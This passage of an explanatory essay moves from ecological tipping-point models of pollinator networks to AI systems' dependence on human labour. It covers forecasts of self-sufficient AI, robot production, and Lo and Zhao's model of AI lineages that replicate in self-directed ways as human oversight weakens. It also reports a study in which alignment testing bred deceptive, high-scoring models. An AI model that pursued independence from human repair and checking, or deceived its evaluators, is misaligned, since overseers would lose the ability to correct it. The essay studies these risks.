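With switching, pollinators still died out, but a few at a time instead of all at once. Generalists lasted longest and sometimes became more abundant for a while as others died out. Specialists with only one plant had no other plant to switch to. Some species were lost at lower stress than in communities without switching. In one typical run, the surviving pollinators concentrated on a few plants while others declined.

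Terpstra and colleagues also made pollinators compete for the food each plant produces. When this competition was strong enough, the points of collapse and recovery merged and hysteresis disappeared. This suggests that models without such competition, including the example with ten pollinators above, overstate how hard it is to reverse a collapse.

The speed at which β falls can also determine whether a pair survives. In the earlier table of obligate pairs, the threshold density is 0.38 when β is 5 and 0.73 when β is 4.1. A pair that a disturbance has reduced to 0.5 will recover if β stays at 5. If β falls slowly to 4.1, the pair has time to climb above 0.73 before the threshold reaches that level. If β falls quickly, the threshold rises above the pair's density and both populations die out, although a pair at its usual density would have survived at 4.1.

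Ecologists call this rate-induced tipping, and *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) studies it in models of recorded pollination networks. In simulations by Terpstra and colleagues, communities that lacked switching collapsed under fast change once stress reached about 70 percent of the level that would eventually destroy them under slow change. Some communities with switching collapsed at 50 percent. This happened only in communities that started at low density.

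It is less clear how often pollinators form new partnerships in nature. Terpstra and colleagues cite evidence that the links in pollination networks change greatly from one survey to the next, but mostly because species use more or fewer of their existing partners. Their model therefore lets pollinators shift effort among plants they could already use, but not add new ones.

### Signs of an approaching collapse

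Slow recovery near a tipping point also changes how population densities fluctuate. If populations recover at a rate λ from small, continual random disturbances, the variance of the density is proportional to 1/λ, and the correlation between two readings one unit of time apart is e^(−λ). In the obligate pair, λ falls from 1.62 at β = 5 to 0.37 at β = 4.1, so the variance of the total density rises about 4.4-fold and the correlation rises from 0.20 to 0.69. An observer could in principle detect both changes without knowing the equations.

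Dakos and Bascompte (2014), in *Critical slowing down as early warning for the onset of collapse*, looked for early warnings of collapse in simulations based on 79 real networks of plants with their pollinators or seed dispersers. They weakened the benefits of mutualism until every species went extinct. Variance and correlation both rose before the collapse began, in single species and in the community's total biomass. The changes in each species also tracked the timing of its extinction. Specialists gave the clearest warning because they died out first.

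The fluctuations may also indicate what will remain after a collapse. In *Foreseeing the future of mutualistic communities beyond collapse*, Lever and colleagues found that recovery slows most in one combination of gains and losses among species. When competition between species was weak, that combination indicated the community's state after the collapse. Stronger competition makes the prediction harder because it can produce oscillations and other complicated changes in density.

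These signals can fail. Moore notes that models with several stable states or the potential for chaos can shift abruptly with no earlier change in variance. A sudden shock, such as a severe drought, can also push a community across its threshold when conditions have not been deteriorating, so there is no trend to detect. Estimating variance and correlation also requires regular counts over a long period, which are hardest to obtain for the rare specialists that should give the best warning.

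Researchers have tested early-warning signals in lakes and laboratory populations, but Bascompte and Scheffer knew of no such test in a network of plants and pollinators. The closest experiment they describe used a food web of one plant, two aphid species and a wasp that attacks both. The web could collapse in more than one way, and the most common outcome was the loss of one aphid species, five times as frequent as the loss of all the insects.

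Work from 2025 also suggests that partial collapse deserves more attention. Halekotte (2025) modeled networks that can settle into full coexistence or into one of many states where only some species are missing, and applied random shocks to them. A pollinator's risk of extinction depended strongly on how specialized it was. *The Identification of Patterns in the Relation Between Biodiversity and Mutualistic Ecosystem* (2025) removed species from models of 24 real networks and found that some networks had redundant species, while in others every species contributed to the average density or to the tipping point. *Utilizing Causal Network Markers to Identify Tipping Points ahead of Critical Transition* (2025) introduced a warning method that tracks changes in how the parts of a system influence one another, but its test on mutualists also used a simulated network.

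## What AI systems need from people and how soon machines could supply it

Today's AI systems depend on people in the way ecologists call obligate. They would stop running if people stopped supplying power and repairing equipment, and their dependence could become facultative only if other machines took over that work. The work forms a chain from mines and chip plants to power stations and data centers. A failure at one link can stop others that have no direct connection to it, as in a network of species.

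### Keeping existing machines running

An AI model is software that runs on chips in a data center, so it needs electricity all the time. When the grid fails, many data centers can switch to their own generators, which have enough fuel for at least a day or two (Practical Engineering, 2022). After that, someone has to deliver more. People also operate and fuel the power plants and repair power lines. Inside the data centers, technicians replace chips, drives and cooling equipment as they fail. Other people maintain the network outside. Lee's examples are climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable and moving through crawl spaces to connect it.

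A small number of machines might keep running long after the grid failed. Solar panels need little maintenance, and robots could salvage spare chips and panels from closed data centers. But the salvaged parts would eventually run out, and the machines would then fail unless they could also make new parts.

### Building more of them

Growth takes much more work than survival. For hardware like today's, Cotra describes mining quartz pure enough for semiconductors, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuit patterns with light), and constructing buildings and power sources for the chips. AI systems could postpone some of this work by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but Cotra expects those gains to run out eventually.

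People still work at every link:

- **Mines:** Lee argues that even where machines do nearly everything, someone has to be at the particular mine to do the rest.
- **Chip plants:** Lee believes that machines already do most of the routine tasks, while people repair the machines and know which settings each one needs. Cotra says that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, is expanding too slowly for the demand she expects within a year or two.
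- **Data centers and power:** a new AI data center can be running within a year, but the energy infrastructure to supply it could take a decade, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*.
- **Other factories:** I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* carries figures from the International Federation of Robotics for 2024. For every 10,000 manufacturing employees there were 267 factory robots in Western Europe, 204 in North America and 131 in Asia. That is one robot for every 37 employees in Western Europe and every 76 in Asia, although one robot may do the work of several people.

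No one has counted how many people the whole chain needs. In her debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions. She wants someone to map the chain, recording what people and robots each do, and then track how the number of people changes. One difficulty is deciding where the chain ends. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the chips and energy that support AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy, because the mines, trucks and machine tools have suppliers of their own.

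### Self-sufficiency and the milestones before it

In January 2026 Cotra proposed the self-sufficient AI population as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in many ways. She means a set of AI systems, with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that sustain them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

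This standard is demanding because the AI systems would have to keep repairing and replacing their equipment and find new materials and power sources as the old ones ran short. They might also have to cope with pollution from their own industry or geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects that this would eventually require science and technology well beyond what people have now.

Capable software alone would not meet the definition. If AI systems could run power plants through robots but people still did the work, the robots might not exist when the AI systems needed them. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition, because forecasters must then estimate how quickly companies would use the new abilities. She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether a self-sufficient population exists, because a few people still do scattered jobs and may or may not be replaceable.

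Weaker milestones would come earlier. The number of people that a given population of AI systems needs could fall from millions to thousands, or those people could stop needing expertise. Cotra imagines unskilled workers wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling them what to do. Such an AI would still need people for physical work, but it would no longer need semiconductor engineers.

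Lee agrees that this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers and hopes people would refuse to live that way. Cotra thinks millions of robots could plausibly do most of the physical work, with only thousands of people filling the gaps.

*The industrial explosion* estimates how much AI direction could raise physical output in an economy where people still do the manual work. More productive workers might double output, better-run organizations might triple it, and moving more people into manual jobs might double it again, for a combined increase of about tenfold. If that is roughly right, an AI population could grow fast without being close to self-sufficient, because it would still depend on people for manual work.

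### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. In the debate, which the magazine *Asterisk* published in 2026, Lee put the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

An earlier study, Yamakawa's *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), produced an even longer estimate. Yamakawa listed 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself, such as self-repair, energy supply and self-replication, and asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate how hard each would be with different amounts of human help. Most of the ratings implied that full independence could take more than a century, and that human help would shorten this considerably. One run with Gemini instead rated the technologies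 easiest for AI systems alone in space. The list is more useful than the predicted dates, because Yamakawa warns against placing much trust in the predictions and the chatbots are now years out of date.

Cotra and Lee agree on much of what self-sufficiency would involve. They disagree about which parts of it are hard.

### Robot bodies or robot minds

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software is not good enough. If she is right, better software could make existing robot bodies useful, and factories already make these in the tens of thousands. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force, which the human hand's many touch sensors help it apply.

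Collier brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors needed to record training data on touch. She also gave the usual reply that a robot could make do with different senses. Driverless cars, for example, have cameras that are worse than human eyes in some ways, but they also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

Some evidence supports each position. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, report that the company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers, which suggests that software can make up for crude hands. Tesla has nevertheless given its Optimus robot about 50 actuators (motorized joints) per hand. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned equipment for them, for instance by fitting bigger knobs.

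Robots do only limited work so far. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports estimates by the market research firm IDC that manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, compared with about 18,500 in all of 2025. About 70 percent went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and centers that collect training data. About 30 percent went into real work, up from 16 percent in 2025.

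Other counts differ, especially on how buyers use the robots. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a total of 19,100 for the same six months, with more than 70 percent for industrial and commercial uses. The two sources may define use differently, since a robot that greets visitors at an exhibition could count as commercial. The earlier count implies about 7,500 working robots and TechNode's implies more than 13,000, both far below the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess.

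The best-documented deployments involve simple, repeated tasks. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic bins at a warehouse in Georgia, a small volume for a large distribution center, according to Sellers. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots from the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 11 months, or about 270 a day. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* describes groups of humanoids on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts.

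None of these robots works in a mine, a chip plant, a power station or a data center. The deployments also do not show whether the robots' bodies or their minds are the obstacle, because either could explain why each robot has only one task. The research firm Gartner predicted in January 2026 that fewer than 20 companies would have humanoids in full production use in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028.

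### Durability and repair

Lee's larger worry is that robots break. A human body can work for decades in many settings, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He compares humanoids with the delivery robots made by the company Starship, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along sidewalks at four miles an hour. When he saw them at a university six years before the debate, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still uncommon. Lee suspects the reasons are poor reliability, the human labor needed for maintenance, and thin profits.

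The effect of durability on numbers is easy to calculate. Let F be the number of working robots, P the number that factories make each year and L the average working life in years:

dF/dt = P − F/L

The fleet stops growing when its size equals annual output multiplied by each robot's working life in years (F = PL). With an output of 3 million a year, robots that last five years level off at 15 million, and robots that last one year level off at 3 million. If they failed for good after a week, there would never be more than about 58,000 working at once. Similarly, robots that build robots grow in number only if each one adds more than one new robot before it wears out, counting all the work from mining to assembly.

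Durability matters less if AI systems need only a few robots. Lee accepts that if they needed only a thousand, they could constantly repair or replace robots that failed every week. His forecast depends on his belief that they would need a very large number.

There is little public evidence on how long humanoid robots last. Agility's Digit has been in commercial use for nearly three years, but that doesn't show how long each robot worked or how often people repaired it. Figure retired its robots after 11 months at BMW, though not necessarily because they had worn out. According to Li (2026), in *China’s humanoid robot race, Part 1*, Chinese manufacturers have shown that they can build humanoids at scale, but it is still unclear whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify doing so.

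### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that no textbook contains. AI Impacts makes the same point about power grids and chip making, where engineers pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship and other organizations have struggled to copy it. An AI that planned to do without these people would first have to test its skills on the entire supply chain.

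Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI systems on this knowledge while the workers are still there, so the systems would not start from textbooks alone. She adds that the systems may also become good enough at learning to work out a new task by trial and error, doing it badly at first.

How strong the financial reason to automate is depends on what limits chip plants. If the problem is a shortage of trained workers, as Collier suggested, citing the difficulty of moving production to the United States, automation would be very profitable. If machines already do most of the routine work, replacing the remaining staff might only save their wages. Lee said he did not know the industry well enough to have a strong view, and neither he nor Cotra had figures on how automated TSMC's plants are, which Cotra's proposed map would show, among other things.

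The thought experiment also removes all the experts at once. If automation is gradual, the AI systems could learn from people for years, and each plant that ran with fewer staff would test how much the systems had learned.

### The last one percent of each job

Lee expects specialized machines to remain cheaper and sturdier than humanoids for most tasks. A robot bolted to the floor can do most of a job while a person brings it parts and repairs it. Companies would automate 95 to 99 percent of the work and hire people for the rest, so production could grow while still requiring people.

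The work left after automation may require more people than its percentage suggests. In an invented example, 30 million people work in the chain, with 20 at each of 1.5 million sites. If machines did 99 percent of the work, the remainder would fill 300,000 full-time jobs. But if every site needed someone on hand, the chain would still need 1.5 million people. This is why Lee doubts that a few thousand people could do the remaining work, though he did not know whether the true number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

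Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the physical work that machines cannot yet do. She compares this with mental work, where programmers first automated narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess. Later, AI systems with broad training learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time.

Robots at work still need some help. Agility reports that its robot Digit moved about 25,000 bins at Schaeffler's sites with roughly 98 percent accuracy. If that means 2 percent of the moves went wrong, people or other machines had to deal with about 500 of them.

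Driverless cars have faced the same problem for longer. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's driverless-car software already handled 99 percent of cases correctly, but nobody could predict when it would reach 99.99 percent. It now performs very well in ordinary traffic. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06.

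The service is also spreading quickly. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites state data showing a monthly record of 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, although the cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that Waymo plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027. That would mean doubling the fleet about every six months. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds that the company will need more teleoperators, who assist the cars remotely.

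Self-driving cars still have trouble with unusual situations. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, which did not solve the problem. After the November ban, Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere but continued rides on city streets. The pause affected five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that it was the second such halt in California that year.

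Both Cotra and Lee can find support in this. Cotra would expect the failures to be in software, as they were, since the cars themselves work, and Lee would expect failures to persist after years of commercial service and an attempted fix. Construction zones also matter for AI's own supply chain, since data centers and power plants are built on sites that change from day to day.

Regulation may matter less within the AI industry. Cotra doubts that rules, habits or physical bottlenecks would delay automation there by more than a couple of years once AI systems can do the work, because companies in the industry do not sell a heavily regulated consumer service and want to automate their own work. This argument seems more convincing for a chip plant than for a new power line or mine, which may need public permission and years of construction.

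### How fast robot production could grow

In an April 2026 article for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. At that pace, output would reach 64,000 in 2026. TechNode reports a similar forecast of 60,000. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that the bank Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China alone from 28,000 to 50,000.

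If the trend continued to 2031, factories would make about 75 million humanoids that year. Denain and Rivière call this projection much more speculative than their others, because the starting numbers are so small and most buyers want robots for research or marketing. IDC expects slower growth. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030, and by October IDC had raised its forecast to more than 750,000. Shipments would have to double about every 11 months to grow from 18,500 in 2025 to 750,000 in 2030.

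Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand for them suddenly became almost unlimited. In the Second World War and the war in Ukraine, comparable shocks multiplied yearly growth factors by 1.4 to 2.2. But new factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

The scarcest components are reducers, gear mechanisms that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them, so the current world supply would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year, even if all of it went to humanoids. Reducers are easier to make than chips, so Denain and Rivière expect that supply to grow. The table compares their estimates for the end of 2030 with IDC's forecast. The last two columns show how long it would take to build a fleet if output then stayed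 constant and no robot wore out.

| Humanoids made per year | Basis | Time to build 5 million | Time to build 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750,000 | IDC's forecast for 2030, without a sudden leap in demand | 7 years | 133 years |
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable after such a leap | 2 to 3 years | 33 to 67 years |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively | 6 to 12 months | 10 to 20 years |
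| 15 million | Would need things to go unusually well | 4 months | 7 years |

Cotra speaks of millions of robot bodies, while Lee envisions 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots and expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to that number. Much of their disagreement about timing is therefore about how many robots AI systems would need. Output would presumably keep growing after 2030, so the longer times in the table are overestimates. However, the table leaves out wear and the time before robots can do the work, both of which would lengthen the estimates.

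These estimates assume that ordinary people design, build and run the factories. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 people to operate them. Once robots can do those jobs, growth could accelerate. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that, with current physical technology and plentiful AI labor, self-replicating robots could double in about a year, whereas the world's most recent doubling of robots took six years.

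Robot costs should fall as production rises. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes they fall 20 percent with each doubling of production, as happened with solar power. Ten doublings would then cut the cost of a $100,000 humanoid to about $10,000. IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 already imply average revenue of about $29,600 per robot, but most of these robots went to labs, schools and exhibitions, so the average does not show the price of one that can do a factory job.

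Tesla's plans are much more ambitious than IDC's forecast. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company has begun making Optimus and that customers could receive the first robots in 2027. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in October that Tesla would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. That rate is about a million a year, more than IDC expects from the whole industry in 2030 and twice what the world's current supply of reducers would allow.

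Trade policy could slow growth outside China. In July 2026 the United States stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots. IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) estimates that the American humanoid market in 2030 could be 58 percent smaller than previously forecast if the rule lasts. American manufacturers still depend on China for motors, actuators, batteries and rare earth materials, and IDC does not expect them to reach mass production before the end of 2028.

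### Routes other than robots

AI systems might not need chip plants or millions of humanoid robots if they found a different technology. Cotra thinks that AI systems far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research, with humans and robots doing the experiments, and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria already replicate within hours from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. The production figures above would be of little use in predicting when such a technology might arrive.

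Lee also looks to biology, but as a reason to expect delay. Human skin heals after a cut, and no factory can make a steel and plastic hand that does the same. Airplanes outperform birds in some respects, yet engineers are far from building a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. Lee thinks that enough intelligent AI systems would probably find a solution, but that it could take decades of work on a new kind of technology.

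There is no direct evidence for either, since no one has built such machines and no AI has been far enough ahead of human scientists to show how much intelligence would speed up the laboratory work. Cotra argues that it is hard to justify giving this route a very low probability, though she does not claim it is likely. This matters for her forecast because slow progress in robotics would rule out one path to self-sufficiency but leave this one open.

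## Models of humans and AI as interacting populations

How AI systems would treat people while they still need them is a separate question from when they could do without them. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would be kind to humans because they would depend on them. Lo and Zhao (2026) modeled this suggestion with two populations in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, natural selection among AI systems can favor helping people, but dependence alone is not enough. If people offer only repairs after failures, selection favors helping them only if they direct those repairs to the systems that help them and AI systems are poor at recovering by themselves.

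### Lineages, shocks and repairs

The individuals in the model are AI instances. Each instance is a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. Instances that share a policy, such as the copies of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. Lo and Zhao assume a cycle takes three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. An instance's offspring are the instances in the next cycle that exist because of it, for example because its revenue paid for them.

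Each generation proceeds as follows:

1. A share f of a lineage's instances provide a service to people, and the rest use all their resources to replicate. Lo and Zhao call the first kind of behavior aligned and the second self-directed. The lineage passes f on to the next generation.
2. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance has m offspring. A helpful one has m(1 − c), because helping costs it a share c of its resources.
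3. With probability p, a shock hits every instance at once. It could be a flaw in shared software, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown.
4. After a shock, each instance has h_A offspring through the lineage's own capacity for repair. Each instance that people restore has another h_H.

Suppose for now that people restore every helpful instance and no others. The lineage then grows by a factor of m(1 − cf) in a normal generation and h_A + h_H f in a shock.

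### Why helping can pay

A lineage's size after many generations is the product of all its growth factors, so one very bad generation can cancel many good ones. Over the long run, the lineage that comes to dominate is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

p ln(h_A + h_H f) + (1 − p) ln(m(1 − cf))

The table compares lineages that cannot repair themselves (h_A = 0), with p = 0.02, c = 0.10, m = 1.5 and h_H = 1. The last column assumes two shocks in 100 generations.

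| Share of instances that help | Growth factor, normal generation | Growth factor, shock | Size after 100 generations, relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.49 | 0.05 | 28% |
| 20% | 1.47 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 50% | 1.43 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 100% | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.6% |

The lineage that never helps has the most offspring on average, 1.47 per generation compared with 1.44 for the lineage in which a fifth of the instances help, but it dies out at the first shock. Helping slightly reduces reproduction in normal times but protects the lineage when everything fails together.

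Setting the derivative of the average logarithm to zero gives the share that selection favors:

f = p/c − (1 − p)h_A/h_H

The favored share is 0 if the formula gives a value below 0, and 1 if it gives a value above 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises with the chance of a shock and falls with the cost of helping. The second term is the part of that insurance the lineage can supply for itself.

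With the numbers above, the favored share is 0.20 when AI systems cannot repair themselves. It falls to 0.10 when their own repair capacity is a tenth of the human one and reaches zero at about a fifth. Lo and Zhao call this point the autonomy threshold. AI systems could pass it long before they are self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, since people could still be doing most of the repairs.

Even complete dependence favors only modest help if shocks are rare. If p were 0.001 instead of 0.02, the favored share would be at most 1 percent.

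People can do better by also rewarding helpful instances in normal generations, for example with extra hardware or data. If the reward at least covers the cost of helping, selection favors lineages in which every instance helps, no matter how well AI systems can repair themselves. With perfect targeting and c at 0.10, the reward would have to be worth 10 percent of what a self-directed instance can finance alone. A smaller reward raises the autonomy threshold but does not remove it. The full reward would become more expensive as instances became able to finance more copies of themselves.

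### Why the help must be targeted

Suppose that helpful AI systems make people healthier and more numerous, and that people then restore every AI system more effectively. Lineages that contributed nothing recover as well as those that helped, without giving anything up. Selection therefore favors not helping, however much AI systems as a whole gain from a thriving human population. Lo and Zhao calculate that if helping reduces fitness by 5 percent and people restore instances without regard to their behavior, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8 percent of its initial value within 50 AI generations. Legumes face the same problem with their bacteria and address it by punishing poor partners.

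People will also make mistakes. Let q be the probability that they restore a helpful instance and 1 − q the probability that they restore a self-directed one. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and no self-repair, the favored share falls from 0.20 at perfect accuracy to 0.15 when q is 0.95 and 0.08 when q is 0.90. It is zero when q is below about 0.855. Self-directed instances are then restored so often that being helpful to gain more restoration is not worthwhile.

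Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, reached a harsher conclusion about imperfect judgment. In their model of a market economy, machines make consumer goods and copies of themselves, and firms decide how much electricity each machine gets. People can consume the most when each machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself, and otherwise makes consumer goods. A software error might produce a machine that makes 1.01 copies. If it received as much electricity as the others, its descendants would multiply about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations while the others only replaced themselves.

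If buyers know exactly how each machine is programmed, they can pay less for faulty machines. Firms then give those machines less electricity, and the fault does not spread. But if buyers judge machines by even slightly unreliable signs of their performance, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing. This happens because, as an error gets smaller, its effect on the machine's price shrinks faster than its advantage in copying, so a small enough error always spreads.

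The two models differ because Lo and Zhao's q stays the same no matter how small the difference between two lineages is. If small departures from helpful behavior are harder to detect than large ones, 86 percent accuracy on obvious cases may not protect anyone. Ely and Szentes, on the other hand, assume that people can unplug machines but cannot correct their software, although developers routinely make such corrections.

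Accuracy may also change as AI systems and people adapt. In most of the cases in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), selecting models through alignment tests produced deceptive models that scored well. All three of the study's measures improved only when it combined better evaluators with tests that adapted to the models.

People's judgment might get worse if they leave more of their thinking to AI. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model whether relying on AI would weaken unaided reasoning in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) links human cognitive capacity to the quality of data and the capability of AI models. Both track skills rather than population sizes, so neither can show whether people or AI systems would die out, but a loss of skill could lower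 q.

### Who pays for the checking

Finding out which AI systems are helpful takes effort. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who check whether an AI system is helpful before they help it and those who help at random. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, the group that checks grows more slowly because only its members spend effort on checking. Their share of the population falls toward zero, and helpful behavior in AI disappears as a result.

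A private benefit for those who check can prevent this, but only if enough people already check. In the example with p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and no self-repair, selection favors any help from AI only if at least 71 percent of people check, even when checkers never make a mistake, and below that level checking benefits nobody.

The model is least realistic in treating checking as a trait that people inherit and that spreads over human generations. In practice, companies and governments decide which AI systems to restore, and they can adopt a rule for everyone at once. They can also free-ride on one another, since a company that pays for careful checks may lose business to one that does not. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change this result.

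They also conclude that direct human control over which AI systems replicate can promote helpful behavior but cannot guarantee that the behavior is genuine or will last.

### Two ways that dependence erodes

A lineage can spend resources on its own capacity for repair instead of on helping people. With c = 0.10, h_H = 1 and perfect targeting, each unit spent on helping people brings the lineage 10 units of restoration. If a unit spent on self-repair yields less than 10, the favored lineage spends nothing on self-repair. Instead, a fifth of its instances each give up a tenth of their resources to help people, which takes 2 percent of the lineage's normal output. If a unit spent on self-repair yields more than 10, the favored lineage spends the same 2 percent on self-repair and nothing on people.

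A small improvement in technology can therefore end helpful behavior abruptly, just as plants can abandon a root fungus when nutrients become easier to get elsewhere. People can delay this change by restoring helpful systems more effectively or judging them more accurately.

The switch is sharp because the model treats the two kinds of repair as interchangeable. If AI systems could restore their own software but still needed people to replace burned-out hardware, one kind of repair would not remove the need for the other, and a lineage might do best by investing in both.

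Dependence can also erode without any new technology. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of instances after each shock. As the AI population grows, each instance receives less human help on average, while its own capacity for repair stays the same. If that capacity starts at 5 percent of human capacity, the favored share of helpful behavior is 0.15. The share falls to 0.10 when the AI population doubles and to almost zero when the population doubles again.

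This loss of helpful behavior is permanent if AI systems can keep growing without human help. In the model, that requires little self-repair. If a shock comes in 5 percent of generations and a lineage grows by half in each of the others, it needs to restore only about one instance in 2,200 after each shock to keep growing. In a simulation with less self-repair than that, AI numbers rose until helpful behavior vanished, but further shocks repeatedly reduced AI numbers and brought helpful behavior back.

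Some help is not diluted in this way, because a repair to shared software can restore every copy that uses it. Lo and Zhao assume this when they consider the survival of both populations.

### When helpful behavior is not enough

Selection could favor some help and still not enough to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao give the growth rate of the human population as

g + E(fu − (1 − f)v)

Here g is the growth rate without AI, u is the benefit of helpful AI activity, and v is the harm done by self-directed activity. E is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI instances per person.

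If exposure can rise without limit, human growth stays positive only if f is at least v/(u + v). When help and harm are equally strong, at least half of all AI activity must be helpful. In the earlier example, selection favored a share of at most 0.20, which would be enough only if u were at least four times v. When exposure has an upper limit, the required share is lower.

If the favored share exceeds the required share, both populations grow forever. If it falls short and AI systems can outgrow people without human help, the human population declines toward zero.

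These conclusions depend heavily on v. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI activity harms people and do not derive this from a model of production, land use or conflict. If v were zero, people would never decline in these equations, even with no helpful AI. The model can show what follows if AI systems that ignore people also harm them, but it provides no evidence that they would.

When AI systems cannot repair themselves, h_A is zero, and the human capacity for restoration falls as people become fewer. Each shock then does more lasting damage to the AI population. As AI numbers drop, so does people's exposure to harm, and the human population recovers. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions, human numbers cannot tend to zero if exposure has an upper limit. In one simulation, the favored share was 0.20 and the required share was 0.32. People declined, the AI population collapsed,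 people recovered, and the AI population began to grow again.

The proof sets no minimum for human numbers, so a fall from eight billion people to a few thousand would be consistent with it. Real populations that small can die out by chance, as the earlier models of epidemics and predators showed, but the simulation cannot represent this because its populations never reach zero. The rescue also depends on a shock arriving in time. With p at 0.02, the chance of no shock in 100 AI generations (25 to 100 years) is 13 percent. Similarly, an obligate exploiter in the consumer–resource model could destroy its partner because its own decline came too late.

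If AI systems can repair themselves and can also outgrow people on their own, changes in human numbers reinforce themselves. A larger human population can restore more AI instances, so AI systems benefit more from helping people, and the extra help lets the human population grow further. When the human population shrinks, it can restore fewer instances, so selection favors less help and the decline speeds up.

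Lo and Zhao simulated this with p = 0.10, c = 0.20, 98 percent accuracy and a required share of 0.32. With these values, selection favors some help once the human capacity for restoration is about twice that of AI, but people are secure only when it is almost six times as large. The human population started below that level and had to reach it before the growing number of AI instances caused the human population to shrink.

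The timing of shocks determined which population won. In one run, five shocks in the first human generation held the AI population back, and the human population passed the required level in the fourth generation. Another run from the same starting point had only one early shock, and the human population declined toward zero. Humans won within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 random sequences of shocks.

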